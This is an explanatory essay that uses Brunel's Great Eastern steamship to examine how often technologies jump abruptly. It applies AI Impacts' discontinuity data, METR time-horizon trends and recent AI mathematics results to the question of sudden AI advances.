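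Korzekwa's explanation fits the timing better than one based on a technical breakthrough. Iron hulls had been in use for more than a decade, and the girder structure came from bridges. The change came in 1852, when a company with no business met an engineer with a plan and the reputation to raise money for it. Still, Brunel based the size on his calculation of how large a ship needed to be to reach the East without refuelling.

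## What does the case say about abrupt advances in AI?

The Great Eastern is one of ten events behind the main result of AI Impacts' discontinuities project, which examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a discontinuity each year, or about 3 percent over thirty years.

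On average, these few steps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common".

### Why 32 percent is probably too high

AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps. The share of other technologies that jump is presumably lower than 32 percent. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside that period.

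Nuño Sempere, who had measured the Great Eastern by length, later tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for discontinuities. Sempere judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia entry. Nineteen seemed to have a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. Sempere called 12 of the 50 "big", or 24 percent. If a third of those turned out to be large and robust on closer study, that would leave 4 of the 50, or 8 percent.

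The one-third figure was a guess, but it has a little support. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. One of its researchers replied to Sempere that some entries on the list were whole fields, such as robotics. Such a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in any one technology. The researcher thought AI might be one of these broad fields, but added that many jumps within it could be harmless, such as one in diagnosing cancer.

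Sempere estimated a 30 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity in AI, and said that the adjustment from the base rate was not principled.

### Sizes jump more often than performance

AI Impacts classes ship size as a product feature, meaning a property of a usable product that is good to have but is not its main purpose. Technical features are basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of a lamp. Performance measures are closer to the purpose of the work, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day.

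| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and everything else averaged 0.7. A few closely related trends account for much of the difference. Two warship trends supply 17 of the 73 jumps in product features, and assuming hyperbolic growth removes all 17. Four trends in the heights of buildings and other structures, which presumably also count as product features, had between five and eight jumps each, and a single tower often counts in several of them. The other ten product features averaged between 2.4 and 3.6 jumps. That is still well above 0.7, but it leaves far fewer independent trends than the 16 counted.

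A builder can often greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. This may also be true of a ship much longer than the Persia.

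AI Impacts presents a theoretical argument that value for money should change more smoothly than technical features. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would hardly change. The main supporting case is nuclear weapons, which were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight but not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. The Great Eastern is a more extreme example, since it was a leap in size but lost its owners money.

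### Which AI measures are like ship size?

The closest match to ship size in AI is the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values that it learns in training). OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about ten times as many as the largest language model of a few months earlier. But its accuracy at predicting text, the task it was trained on, seems to have stayed close to the existing trend. Training compute and spending also measure what goes into a system, and a developer with enough money can raise all three suddenly without any new idea.

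Chess ratings, error rates and the length of the tasks a model can finish come closer to measuring performance. Size and performance are connected, because more compute usually improves performance, just as Brunel made his ship large so that it could carry enough coal. The Great Eastern's owners found that good performance does not guarantee demand.

The blogger Scott Alexander parodied forecasts that rely on size in an essay excerpted on a wiki page titled *Katja Grace*. In the parody, a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist reasons that the moon travels through space and is 220 miles across (a poor estimate), so a ship 220 miles long should be able to do it too. Ships passed 100 metres in about 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, which suggests a doubling every 15 years. On that trend, a 220-mile ship would arrive in about 2020. The date isn't absurd,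 even though the length of ships didn't determine when people could travel through space.

### Would human-level AI arrive in a jump?

In 2018 AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a large discontinuity near human-level AI and found none convincing, although it called the question open. One argument was that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, but jumps in progress have still been rare.

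Another argument was that AI could speed up its own development. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and seldom grow fast enough to dominate everything else, but said it would change its mind if given a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a heavily redacted November 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That supports the feedback argument more than anything available in 2018, though a doubled pace is a faster trend and not yet a jump.

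The base rate has also changed. AI Impacts had confirmed only about five discontinuities of more than ten years when it wrote the 2018 review, but had 88 by 2020.

Paul Christiano, who helped to start AI Impacts, argued in an essay on AI progress that features nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time, but that AI's usefulness should grow more steadily because developers will be trying to make it useful. This distinction fits the ship well. In a 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to arrive suddenly and catastrophically, objected that small technical steps can still have abrupt results. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance. Go performance was also a feature that people had been trying to improve.

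A commenter on Sempere's estimate attributed AlphaGo's leap to a sudden increase in resources. If so, AlphaGo resembles the Great Eastern, which also came from spending far more than usual on methods that mostly already existed. The difference is that the spending on AlphaGo improved its play, which is what its developers wanted.

Korzekwa discussed the comparison with ships in 2022, in the comments on an essay about how major inventions arrive. Most of Korzekwa's examples were inventions that were barely useful at first and then improved quickly. A commenter suggested that AI might instead be like big ships or buildings, which are mostly larger versions of what already exists. Korzekwa thought this was possible. Building heights had tracked the limits of technology very poorly, and if AI did the same, the first dangerous system might not be a weak one. But Korzekwa expected AI to be different,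 because most capabilities that worry people are much more valuable than height, so developers would not leave them unused for long. Korzekwa offered penicillin as a counterexample, since it was valuable and still went undeveloped for about a decade.

Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that one can find any pattern in history by freely choosing the technology, period and measure. Early measurements of atomic masses, the commenter said, were a better guide to the power of nuclear weapons than any trend in explosives. The Great Eastern partly supports this argument, since reasonable choices put the ship anywhere from 11 to more than 400 years early. But physicists could predict the energy in uranium because they already had the theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of how capable an AI system will be, so AI forecasters have less to use instead of past trends.

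### How large can a jump in AI be?

AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI itself, and neither had a jump of ten years. The rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 was at most four or five years ahead of its trend, in about 2007. AlexNet, an early deep-learning system, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two years of results. Both cases are now old and provide little evidence about today's systems.

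The ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach in a field that moves quickly. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or about a billionfold increase. The Great Eastern was six times the size of the largest warship, and a sixfold jump in time horizon would equal about ten months of progress. The commenter who explained AlphaGo by its resources similarly estimated that a secret $1 trillion project, when the largest known ones cost about $100 million, would have put AI less than four years ahead of its trend.

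A real example is much smaller. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. The newer model was about six months ahead of trend if horizons had been doubling every seven months, and less than three months ahead if they had been doubling every four. The uncertainty is larger than either figure, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the seven-month trend, that range runs from slightly late to nearly two years early.

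The scale can also create apparent jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Growth rates are more reliable than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

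### A jump or a faster trend?

Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A jump is therefore a reason to expect more fast progress, although Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. Part of the link may come from the method, which compares the first point of a faster period with the old, slow rate and so can count that point as a jump.

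The Great Eastern is an exception. Its jump in size led to about forty years without a larger ship. The Egyptian pyramids are another exception. Five of them broke the height record within about a century, and then nothing taller was built for nearly 4,000 years.

Measures of AI show the opposite pattern, a clear change of pace without one very large step. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that a bent line fits the data better than a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar speed-up on several measures, at about the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*,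 ryan_greenblatt (2025) pointed out that much larger training runs did not produce any very large jumps in 2025.

The faster pace may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

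Mathematics is the best recent candidate for an abrupt advance in AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI systems could match the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI Impacts counts only progress that comes on one occasion, however, and these were many separate results spread over months.

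*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a day in October 2026 when OpenAI released papers on 372 open math problems. The papers fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. They included proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important. The size of any jump therefore depends on whether one counts each proof separately or the whole release at once.

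The size of the advance also depends on which problems are used for comparison. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year, though some had been solved years earlier. At that rate, the roughly 234 problems fully solved in OpenAI's papers would be about three and a half years of progress, well short of the ten-year threshold. But OpenAI's were major open problems, which people presumably solve less often, so the release may have been a bigger step.

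A new, faster rate is the better description so far. One of the October papers proved part of what the Riemann hypothesis implies about prime numbers, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the whole hypothesis. The method is also cheap to repeat. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical October result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, whereas the Great Eastern ruined the company that built it.

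The count may not stay this high. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the October papers covered only 372 of them. If the remaining problems are harder, the count will slow down even if the systems keep improving.
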